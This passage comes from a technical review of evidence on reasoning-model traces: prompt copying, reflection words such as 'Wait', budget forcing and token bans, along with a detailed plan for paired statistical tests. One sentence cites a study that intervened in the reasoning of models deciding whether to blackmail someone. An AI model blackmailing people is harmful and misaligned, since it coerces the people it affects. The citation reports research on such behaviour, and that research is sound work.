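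They traced this behaviour to attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. Some heads match the current text to an earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to repeat whatever came next. Disabling the 16 heads that did this most strongly cut Gemma 3n's copying rate from 4.97% to zero, while disabling 16 random heads only reduced it to 4.65%. The other five models showed the same contrast, with copying falling to 0.04% or less when the strongest heads were disabled.

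This failure is different from a short restatement followed by a solution, and the models were small. But the mechanism would explain why copied text is so predictable. Once a restatement has begun, the copying heads make the next word nearly certain, which raises the prefix term in the whole-trace gap whether or not the restatement is useful.

With long prompts, heavy copying can even go with lower accuracy. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, tested seven reasoning models on arithmetic problems buried in thousands of tokens of irrelevant description. They measured the share of ten-token sequences in each trace that also occurred in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64,000-token prompts, accuracy was 55–64% when this share was below 0.4. Above 0.4, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The pattern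 held among problems that required similar numbers of steps, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

What the model copied mattered as much as how much it copied. Correct traces contained more of the facts needed for the solution and less of everything else. Fang and colleagues then trained models with a reward for overlap with the relevant facts and a penalty for overlap with the rest. This shortened the reasoning and improved average accuracy by up to 4.6 points over training on correctness alone. Nearly everything in a GSM8K question is relevant, so repeating it in full does roughly what this reward encourages. Repeating a long document in full could be harmful.

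Repeating the prompt often helps models that answer without reasoning, and the padding control makes length an unlikely cause. For reasoning models, Hao and colleagues have shown that telling a model to look back at the question can fix some failed solutions, and that training on traces with restatements probably helped two Qwen models on grade-school problems. They have not shown that the restatement itself caused either improvement, and their likelihood gap should not count as evidence that it did.

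## Attributing an accuracy gain to a token pattern

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check or reconsider a step, and many researchers have credited the word with part of the models' success. They call "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" reflection words. A broader term, thinking tokens, also covers connectives such as "So" and "Therefore". Four kinds of evidence can support a claim that such a word improves accuracy:

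| Evidence | Comparison | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Right answers and wrong answers | Hard questions prompt the word more often |
| Insertion | The same trace continued with and without the word | Extra tokens, a later answer or the interruption itself |
| Suppression | The same model with the word allowed and banned | Shorter traces, or a synonym that hides a real effect |
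| Training | Models trained with and without the word | Other differences between the training traces |

Co-occurrence can show that a word predicts success, but not that it causes success. The other three methods use interventions, but these always change more than the word.

### Words that accompany wrong answers

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability a model gave to each word at the start of a paragraph, and averaged it separately over traces with correct and wrong answers. For R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Alternatively" was also more likely in wrong traces (9.0% against 3.7%), while "Therefore" was more likely in correct ones (4.1% against 1.6%). For some words, the association depended on the model. "The", for example, was associated with correct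 answers in R1-32B and with wrong answers in QwQ-32B.

Taken causally, these figures would mean that "Wait" does harm. Hwang and colleagues suggest instead that models use it to repair reasoning that has gone wrong. But differences in difficulty could produce the same gap without either effect. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 95% right answers and "Wait" opening 10% of paragraphs, and half are hard, with 30% right answers and "Wait" opening 30%. Suppose also that the word has no connection with success within either half. Easy questions then supply 76% of the right answers but only 7% of the wrong ones, so the averages are

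$$0.76\times10\%+0.24\times30\%=14.8\%\quad\text{and}\quad 0.07\times10\%+0.93\times30\%=28.6\%.$$

This is slightly larger than the gap in the real data.

A word can still help predict whether an answer is correct without causing it to be correct. Hwang and colleagues scored 32 responses to each AIME24 problem by their mix of "correct" and "incorrect" words, dropped the lowest-scoring fifth and took a majority vote among the rest. This solved zero to two more of the 30 problems than an ordinary majority vote, depending on the model. The score also rose with the models' stated confidence, with a rank correlation of 1 in two of four models. For the other two, the published correlations and significance levels are possible only with five or six data points, presumably averages for each level of confidence, so they are weak evidence about individual traces.

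Raw counts are even harder to interpret, because a longer trace has more room for every word. In *Control-R*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted "Wait" in traces from four benchmarks. On each one, the highest count came from a trace with a wrong answer. On AIME 2024, the maximum was 255 for wrong answers and 160 for correct ones, and on AIME 2025 it was 250 and 38. They also infer from the averages that moderate use may improve precision, but those averages can't be counts per trace, because the AIME 2024 average for correct answers is 1.05 even though every correct trace contained at least five.

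A controlled experiment gives better evidence that models write "Wait" in response to trouble. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) took the correct opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and let a model continue from both. In a version of the open model OLMo-3 7B trained with reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of those without. Each pair came from the same problem, so the problem's difficulty can't explain the difference.

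They summarise how well the word separates the two cases with a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d'=z(\text{rate after errors})-z(\text{rate after correct steps}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It was 1.29 after reinforcement learning and 0.77 before, when the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%. So the evidential value of "Wait" can change during training, even within one family of models.

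"Wait" can also detect errors well and still be a false alarm most of the time. If one step in ten contained an error, the later rates imply that only about a quarter of the "Wait"s would follow an error.

### Peaks of mutual information

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, make a stronger claim about thinking tokens, based on the model's internal activity. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

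$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If eight answers are equally likely and a clue narrows them to two, the clue carries ln 8 − ln 2, or 1.39 nats.

Qian and colleagues used HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to estimate the mutual information between the model's internal state at each token and its internal state when it read the reference solution. They defined a peak as a value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile of the trace. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. When they converted the states at the peaks back into words, "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" were among the most common. The traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a limit of 512, so the analysis probably covers only the opening of most solutions.

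They argue that the peaks matter because the chance of a wrong answer, $p_e$, has an upper limit that falls as information accumulates:

$$p_e\le\frac12\left[H(y)-\sum_{j} I(y;h_j\mid h_1,\dots,h_{j-1})\right],$$

where $y$ is the answer and $h_j$ is the internal state at token $j$. But the terms in this sum are *conditional*. They count only what each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas the measured peaks are unconditional. Suppose that a model has just worked out that the area of a circle is 25π and now writes "So". Its state at that point may carry a great deal of information about the answer, all of which was already there. A peak like this would leave the error bound unchanged, so the peaks alone don't show that the words do any work.

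### Making a model continue

In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing with s1, a model they had trained on traces for only 1,000 questions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator shortens the reasoning by adding an end-of-thinking marker when the trace reaches a limit, and lengthens it by blocking that marker when the model is about to stop and adding "Wait" instead. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning, which made adding "Wait" look like an easy way to improve a model.

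Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the halves separately on AIME 2024. Most of the trend came from the limit. A low limit forces the model to answer before it is ready, so accuracy rises as the limit is relaxed, and this happened even in models with no training on long traces. Adding "Wait" made little difference:

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
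|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is three more correct answers out of 90. The first "Wait" changed 27 of that model's answers but increased the number of correct ones by only one. In s1's published outputs, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell again with the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem.

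A simple model explains why repeated prompting can stall or do harm. Let $a$ be the current accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a "Wait" corrects, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

$$a'=a(1-b)+(1-a)r.$$

If the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches $r/(r+b)$ regardless of where it starts. With $r=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, that limit is 67%. A model that starts at 50% will improve and one that starts at 80% will get worse, even though the word is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

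The effect of the same words also depends on how the model was trained. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) made 7-billion-parameter models continue up to eight times, rotating between "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait". The version trained with the paper's method outperformed the others after two, four and six continuations, but its performance dipped at eight. A version trained with an older method, STaR, got steadily worse.

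More recent evidence suggests that the benefit can disappear completely. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a model after reinforcement learning with a fixed token budget. With a total budget of 64,000 tokens, adding "Wait" lengthened its outputs by about 2,600 tokens on competition mathematics, 2,700 on science questions and 2,650 on programming. But accuracy had already levelled off at 16,000 tokens on mathematics and science, and at 32,000 on programming.

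Under a tight token limit, delaying the answer can by itself lower accuracy. In another of the paper's comparisons, a model that reasoned normally with a limit of 4,216 tokens got 0.6% of the answers right, because it rarely finished. Forcing it to answer in time raised this to 9.4%. An inserted "Wait" could therefore look harmful under a low limit merely because it pushed the answer past that limit.

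These tests compare continuing with stopping, so any benefit could come from the additional tokens or from a second chance to answer. In the filler experiments, some models benefited even from meaningless tokens. Perhaps any word that keeps the model going would work. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a new token for this purpose.

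Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step to isolate the word's effect. They had decided in advance to check whether the model then restated its last result with a different value. In the OLMo-3 model after reinforcement learning, such changes were 1.2 percentage points less frequent after "Wait," than after "Next," (95% interval −4.5 to 2.0). But a language model that judged the same continuations counted about 15 points more revisions after "Wait,".

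Neither result is reliable. When another model checked 50 of the value changes the automatic test had flagged, it confirmed only five. The judge missed nearly three quarters of the revisions that human annotators identified. Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive, which seems right. Even a clear increase in revisions wouldn't have shown a gain in accuracy, because the steps were already correct.

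### Banning the word

Suppression works by setting a word's probability to zero whenever the model chooses its next token. Hwang and colleagues banned the words that they had found to accompany right answers, those that accompany wrong answers, or both. The figures are average accuracies on AIME24, GPQA Diamond and MATH500:

| Model | No ban | "Correct" words banned | "Incorrect" words banned | Both banned |
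|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

In the first two models, banning the words that go with wrong answers hurt accuracy more than banning the words that go with correct ones. This fits the idea that models use the "incorrect" words to recover from mistakes. If the words caused the errors they appear with, banning them should have helped. The third model, a successor to s1 trained on about 1,000 traces, did better without the "correct" words. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it had copied the words without learning to use them well. Not all the words in these groups are reflective, though. R1-32B's "incorrect" words include "In" and "If", which a model may need for ordinary sentences.

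Qian and colleagues found that banning their thinking tokens clearly reduced accuracy on mathematics. They added a control, banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens, which had almost no effect. But the control matched only the number of tokens, not how often the model would have used them. A vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, so a few chosen at random will probably never come up in a mathematics problem. A fairer control would ban connectives that are as common as "So" and "Wait" but don't introduce a new step.

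Banning a word can also fail to suppress the behavior it signals because the model uses other words instead. Kou and colleagues found an example in OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, an Nvidia model trained on reasoning traces. It wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens but opened sentences with "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times. Banning "Wait" in such a model would change almost nothing, even if its reasoning depended heavily on reconsidering earlier steps.

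Longer lists reduce this problem but make the result harder to attribute to any one word. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) built its list from the 15 most frequent words it identified in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. It reports that banning them makes reasoning more efficient while keeping performance acceptable. This claim concerns the trade-off between efficiency and accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a ban can reduce accuracy.

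### Learning to reason without "Wait"

The clearest evidence that large accuracy gains don't require the word "wait" comes from training. Kou and colleagues examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait", without first training it on reasoning traces. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 cases, "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, and none of the other reflection phrases on their list replaced it.

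Two models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, reached similar accuracy on MATH500 but differed greatly in how often they wrote "wait". One, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, scored 89.5% and wrote the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 91.4% after reinforcement learning alone and wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. An evaluator who looked only at the first model would see accuracy and "wait" increase together and might credit the word for the gain. The comparison doesn't show that "wait" is useless in the first model, and scores this high on MATH500 leave little room for differences to appear.

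Kou and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences began with "Wait," and a second copy on traces that used "Next," instead, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the first model's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2% and the second's from 40.2% to 66.6%. The "Wait," model finished slightly ahead but gained slightly less, 24.3 points compared with 26.4.

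By the end, reinforcement learning had almost completely removed "wait" from the first model. The final scores therefore compare the lasting effects of two kinds of training data, rather than a model that uses the word with one that doesn't. The experiment does show that this form of training did not favor keeping the word. Other training recipes increased its use, and one more than doubled its frequency in OLMo-3.

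### Early and late uses

A single average for "Wait" may hide the difference between uses that help and uses that waste tokens. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points, measured the probability of the correct answer at each, and found where it rose most. They called a "wait" before this jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. Rethinks typically explored an alternative ("Wait, but in this case…"), while recalls checked a solution the model had already reached.

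The s1.1 model, trained on the smaller set, seems to have learned to write rethinks better than it learned to use them. It wrote about 1.5 times as many as R1-32B, but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer within the next 384 tokens. This comparison between models is useful, but the labels don't establish that a rethink caused the jump. Every trace has a largest rise somewhere, and any word before it, even "the", precedes a jump. Testing whether rethinks matter would require measuring how often the probability jumps after other words in similar places.

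Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, connect position with likelihood. For each token, they subtract the trace's mean log-probability and divide by its standard deviation. They then examined four uses of "Wait" in one trace:

| Position in the trace | Normalised log-probability | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Token 54 | +0.47 | Productive: finds a misreading |
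| Token 103 | +0.22 | Productive: mild correction |
| Token 575 | −3.87 | Wasteful: confused hesitation |
| Token 1,273 | −4.13 | Wasteful: questions a confirmed step and adds 700 tokens |

The pattern is plausible, but four words from one trace can't establish it. Position and probability also change together, so we can't tell which matters. Later doubts aren't always wasteful, either. In the geometry trace described earlier, the second doubt rescued the solution.

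### How one token changes everything after it

Changing one word in a trace also changes what the model writes after it. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows this in three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and the traces that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer. Forcing each opening on the same questions produced the same pattern, so the opening word itself affects length.

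The obvious explanation is that "Okay" leads to a more rambling second sentence, which leads to a longer third one. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking the first 200 tokens of a trace, replacing only the first token and leaving the other 199 alone. The model then continued from there. These are their results on MATH500 for traces that originally began with "To" or "First":

| Model | Remaining tokens, original opening | Remaining tokens, "Okay" | Accuracy, original opening | Accuracy, "Okay" |
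|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 266 | 2,260 | 62.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 240 | 1,104 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama 8B | 278 | 1,991 | 53.4% | 66.8% |

Changing one token 199 places earlier raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points. The models wrote between 4.6 and 8.5 times as much afterwards, and this extra reasoning, rather than the word "Okay" itself, probably produced most of the gain. The reverse swap, from "Okay" or "Alright" to "To" or "First", shortened the remaining reasoning by 19–41% but lowered accuracy by at most about two points. A token's effect on accuracy can therefore depend heavily on how much reasoning the model would have done without it.

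To find out how the opening word's influence lasts, Liu and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities under two different openings, with the rest of the text identical. The probabilities barely changed at most positions. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total difference, and attention to the opening word was also higher there. Blocking attention to the first token at these positions reduced the length gap between outputs opening with "First" and those opening with "Okay" by 51–96%. Blocking it at every third position reduced the gap less, even though it covered more of the text.

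This matters for likelihood scores too, because an evaluator who used suffix control to compare the two openings would average over many positions where the opening made no difference. A small average difference per token could hide a few choices that made the solution several times longer.

The size of the effect varied by task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, switching to a "short" opening after 200 tokens reduced the remaining length by only 5–13%. All three models learned from the same teacher, so other model families may behave differently.

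### Where interventions support a token-level effect

The case for reflection words is better when it concerns *when* a model can use them. Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, ban words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" only when the model already seems sure of its answer. At each paragraph break, they prompt for a trial answer and compute a certainty score,

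$$C=1-\frac{\text{mean entropy of the trial answer's tokens}}{\log|V|},$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Above a threshold of 0.9, they ban the words with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.926 gives a 26% chance of a ban. The threshold is less strict than it sounds. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a score of 0.9 means an average entropy of about 1.2 nats, equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely tokens.

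They compared this rule with bans that ignored certainty, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and the 40 problems of AMC23, a mathematics competition:

| Chance that the words are banned | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 100% | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Depends on certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

The most informative comparison is between the last row and the 50% ban. Both use the same word list and produce traces of nearly the same length, so neither vocabulary nor token count can easily explain the 8.3-point difference. The two differ in timing, but with three attempts at each problem, the gap is ten answers out of 120, which could still be partly luck (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.08).

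Across seven models and four benchmarks, the method shortened outputs by 18.5–41.9% on average and changed average accuracy by between −3 and +3 points. This is good evidence that many reflections are unnecessary once the model has settled on an answer, although accuracy sometimes fell. The same 7-billion-parameter model, for example, dropped from 91.3% to 87.6% on MATH500.

There is also some evidence that the model's internal state just before "Wait" affects the reasoning that follows. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified a small set of internal features that raise or lower the word's probability. Depending on which feature they altered, the model might start over, recall prior knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check its work.

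These results support a connection between the word and real changes in reasoning, but at least part of the cause comes before the word appears. The model may produce "Wait" because it has already begun to reconsider. If so, inserting the word without that internal state might have little effect, which would help explain why budget forcing so often produces the same answer again.

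## Planning a test that can settle the question

Hao and colleagues did not settle whether restating the question halfway through a trace raises accuracy. They tested only failed traces, inserted a phrase that didn't contain the question, and didn't compare it with neutral text. An experiment with six versions, or arms, could fix all three problems.

### Six arms from one prefix

The evaluator samples one trace per question, whatever its final answer, and cuts it at the sentence break nearest the halfway point. The model then continues from this prefix six times, each time after a different insertion:

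| Arm | Text inserted after the prefix |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Neutral | Fluent text that doesn't mention the question, such as "Now I will carry on with the next part of the work" |
| Cue | "Now I need to look back at the question again", then neutral text |
| Restatement | The cue, then the question word for word |
| Other question | The cue, then a different question |
| Shuffled | The cue, then the question's own words in random order |

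For any one question, all five insertions have the same number of tokens. Copying the question word for word is safer than having a model paraphrase it, because a paraphrase can add a hint. These comparisons separate the possible causes:

| Difference in accuracy | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral minus none | Length, together with the interruption |
| Cue minus neutral | The instruction to look back |
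| Other question minus cue | The style of a restatement |
| Shuffled minus cue | The question's vocabulary |
| Restatement minus other question | Content, including the question's own words |
| Restatement minus shuffled | Content beyond the words themselves |

The main comparison is restatement minus neutral, which shows whether the restatement does more than an equal amount of harmless text. The other comparisons help explain the result, but two of them use controls that may do harm. A model told to look back may start solving the other question, so a large lead for the restatement could partly reflect harm in that control. Shuffled words are strange text and may also do harm. Comparing both controls with neutral would reveal a net loss, but not harm that a benefit cancelled out.

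A model may also ignore text that it wouldn't have written, so if the restatement has no effect, that may be the reason. In *Thought Branches*, researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby plan in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model itself had generated at that point.

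A positive control, meaning a change that should certainly work, can help rule this out. Carlon and colleagues checked their method with scripted traces that revealed the answer early or late, and measured accuracy rose from 25% to 100%, as expected. The evaluator could insert a correct intermediate result into about a hundred failing traces. If that changes nothing, the model isn't using inserted text, and a null result for restatement is only weak evidence that restatement has no effect.

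### Including traces that would have succeeded

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, worked only with problems that all nine of their models had solved. They altered each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations every time. The models usually recovered. But because every original trace was correct, the experiment could detect harm and not rescue. Starting from failures has the opposite limitation.

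A sample of ordinary traces allows both, so it shows whether the repairs outnumber the correct solutions that the insertion spoils.

The evaluator should also report accuracy separately for traces whose original answer was right and those whose original answer was wrong. It has to sort traces by the original answer, not by the result of the "none" arm. Continuations are random, so even two runs of the same arm will disagree on some questions, and sorting by the "none" arm would make those disagreements look like rescue and harm.

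Problem difficulty also matters, because fixing 10% of a model's failures raises its accuracy by two percentage points if it starts at 80%, but by five if it starts at 50%. A strong model has little room to improve on grade-school problems.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Because the arms share questions and prefixes, the evaluator can compare them question by question. Here is an invented result for 1,040 questions, with one continuation per arm:

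| | Neutral right | Neutral wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement right | 790 | 78 |
| Restatement wrong | 47 | 125 |

The restatement arm has 868 correct answers (83.5%) and the neutral arm has 837 (80.5%). In 915 of the pairs the arms agree, and as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, such pairs carry no information about a difference between them. McNemar's test uses only the other 125. If the two insertions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. With $b=78$ and $c=47$, the test statistic is

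$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{30^2}{125}=7.2,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.007. Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 83.5% with 80.5% would give a p-value of about 0.08. The data are identical, but the unpaired test includes all the variation in difficulty between questions, which the pairing removes.

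An exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities, is safer when there are few disagreements. Carlon and colleagues use it when there are fewer than 25. The choice can matter even in large samples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared two models on 10,042 questions and got a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact one.

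### How many problems are enough

The number of problems depends on the gain the evaluator wants to detect, $\delta$, and the share of pairs that disagree, $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987 gives

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a 3-point gain with 12% of pairs disagreeing, this is

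$$\frac{(1.96\times0.346+0.84\times0.345)^2}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}040.$$

| Gain to detect | Pairs that disagree | Problems needed, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 5 points | 20% | 625 |
| 3 points | 12% | 1,040 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 12% | 9,400 |

Kotawala's slightly simpler formula gives 1,039 and 150 where the table lists 1,040 and 155. In Kotawala's simulations, the exact and continuity-corrected tests had about 76% power when the target was 80%. A 10% larger sample should make up the difference, or about 1,150 problems and 6,900 continuations for the 3-point design.

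It is reasonable to plan for a test that can detect a gain of 3 points. When Wang and Reid lengthened traces without changing the reasoning, the typical gain was 1 to 4 points. Assuming a gain of 10 points would be rash, because the published gains of about that size came only from failures.

The share of disagreements is harder to guess. Running the "none" arm twice on a couple of hundred questions gives a rough estimate and takes little compute. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a question from a given prefix, two independent continuations disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so random sampling alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Because this pilot uses only the "none" arm, it doesn't reveal the results of the planned comparisons.

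### The trouble with thirty problems

Many papers on reasoning test their methods on the 30 problems of one year's AIME. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a true gain of three points is less than one extra correct answer. If the two arms disagree on 20% of the problems, there are six disagreements, and the exact test is significant only if all six favor the same arm (p = 0.03). If they disagree on 12%, there are only three or four disagreements, too few for any result to be significant.

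*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reverses the calculation to find the smallest gain that a finished comparison could reliably have detected. With 35 disagreements among 200 questions, that gain was 8.3 points. For 30 problems and 20% disagreement, the same formula gives 23 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gain of 20 points. *SudoBench* (2026), with just 45 scenarios per comparison, publishes a table of the detectable effect for each possible number of disagreements. Other small benchmarks should include a similar table.

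Scores also change when a model retakes the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure can't be right for independent runs, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 problems is at most 9.1 points. It may be the range between runs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a training method, gives 15 points as the largest spread between two runs and concludes that a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

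Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that the accuracy of one small model on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and that changing the sampling temperature moved some scores by up to 15 points. All six arms should therefore run on the same hardware and software with the same settings, preferably interleaved so that a change partway through affects every arm.

### Sampling each question more than once

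Averaging several continuations per question reduces the noise. On AIME 2024, one model's score in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) had a standard deviation of 2.0 points with eight samples per problem. The models in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 samples per problem. This roughly matches theory, since four times as many samples should halve the noise.

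But those figures describe repeated runs on the same 30 problems. Another 30 problems might favor the other arm, and no amount of resampling will reveal that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. For a paired comparison with $N$ questions and $K$ samples per question in each arm, the variance of the estimated gain is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right).$$

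Here $\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the true gain varies from question to question, and $\sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$ measures the randomness of the answers. Wang found that sampling variance was usually the larger of the two. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference had to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

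Suppose sampling accounts for 80% of the variance in the restatement test. With eight continuations per arm, the variance per question falls to 0.2 + 0.8/8, or 30% of its original value, so the test needs about 310 questions instead of 1,040. However, it then needs about 2,500 continuations per arm instead of 1,040. New questions are therefore a better use of compute than repeated sampling, which is most useful when good questions are scarce.

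The eight continuations of one question are not eight independent tests. With the same 80% share, 150 questions with eight continuations per arm give 1,200 pairs but carry only as much information as 500 separate questions. McNemar's test on all 1,200 would be overconfident. The evaluator should instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions:

1. Average the results for each question within each arm.
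2. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all six averages for a question together.
3. Recompute the gain, and repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the gains as the interval.

If the questions come in families, such as variants of one template, resampling should draw whole families. Subject areas can matter just as much. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's estimate of the required sample rose from 432 to 13,621 questions once it accounted for the gap between them being concentrated in certain subjects.

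### Several comparisons and one plan

An evaluator who tries ten useless token patterns, each at the 5% level, has a 40% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. The six-arm test has one main comparison and six others, so it has the same problem on a smaller scale.

A sensible plan is to test the main comparison at 5% and apply Holm's correction to the other six. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A comparison that has to pass the strictest threshold needs about 54% more problems for 80% power than a test at 5%, or about 1,600 for a 3-point difference. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts on the same documents. It first uses Cochran's Q to test for any difference among the prompts, then runs exact McNemar tests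 with Holm's correction.

Because the comparisons share arms, their errors are correlated, and a bootstrap can use this to limit how much the intervals must widen. Carlon and colleagues ran nine arms on 500 questions with eight samples each. In every bootstrap draw they recorded the largest error across 16 comparisons, and they used those errors to set intervals that hold for all 16 at once. The interval for their clearest gain, 3.8 points, widened by about a quarter, from 2.1–5.6 to 1.7–6.0. Dividing the significance level by 16 instead would have widened it by about half.

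None of this helps if the evaluator chooses the main comparison after seeing the results. Before the first full run, the evaluator should publish a dated plan that fixes the comparisons, the number of questions, the exclusions, the statistical test, the method of extracting answers and the rule for stopping. Checking the p-value every hundred questions and stopping once it drops below 0.05 produces far too many false positives. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of questions required.

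### Equal token budgets

Each run should have the same limit on total tokens, counting the prefix, the insertion and the continuation, so that the insertion doesn't give a run extra tokens for reasoning. With a limit of 8,000, a 400-token prefix and a 70-token insertion leave 7,530 tokens for the continuation, compared with 7,600 in the "none" arm.

An insertion can also change how much the model writes afterwards. Von Recum and colleagues found that irrelevant or misleading text could lengthen traces by more than 200%. As with an inserted "Wait", a tight token limit could therefore penalise the arms with the longest outputs. The main analysis should use a generous limit and count unfinished answers as wrong. A second analysis at a tight limit would show whether the insertion is worth the tokens it uses.

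### What to report and how to read it

A report of the experiment should include:

- the accuracy of all six arms, and every planned difference with its interval
- the two-by-two counts for the main comparison, or the averages for each question if there were several samples
- results split by whether the original trace ended correctly
- tokens written after the insertion, and the share of runs that reached the limit
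- the exact insertions, model versions, sampling settings and hardware
- the plan, any departures from it, and the result of the positive control
- results from at least two model families, since *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that some effects are specific to Qwen models.

In the table below, two arms "match" only if the 95% interval for their difference excludes any gain large enough to matter. With 1,040 questions and arms that disagree on 12% of them, the interval extends about 2.1 points either way, so an estimate of zero would rule out a 3-point gain. The same estimate from 30 problems would rule out only very large gains.

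| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
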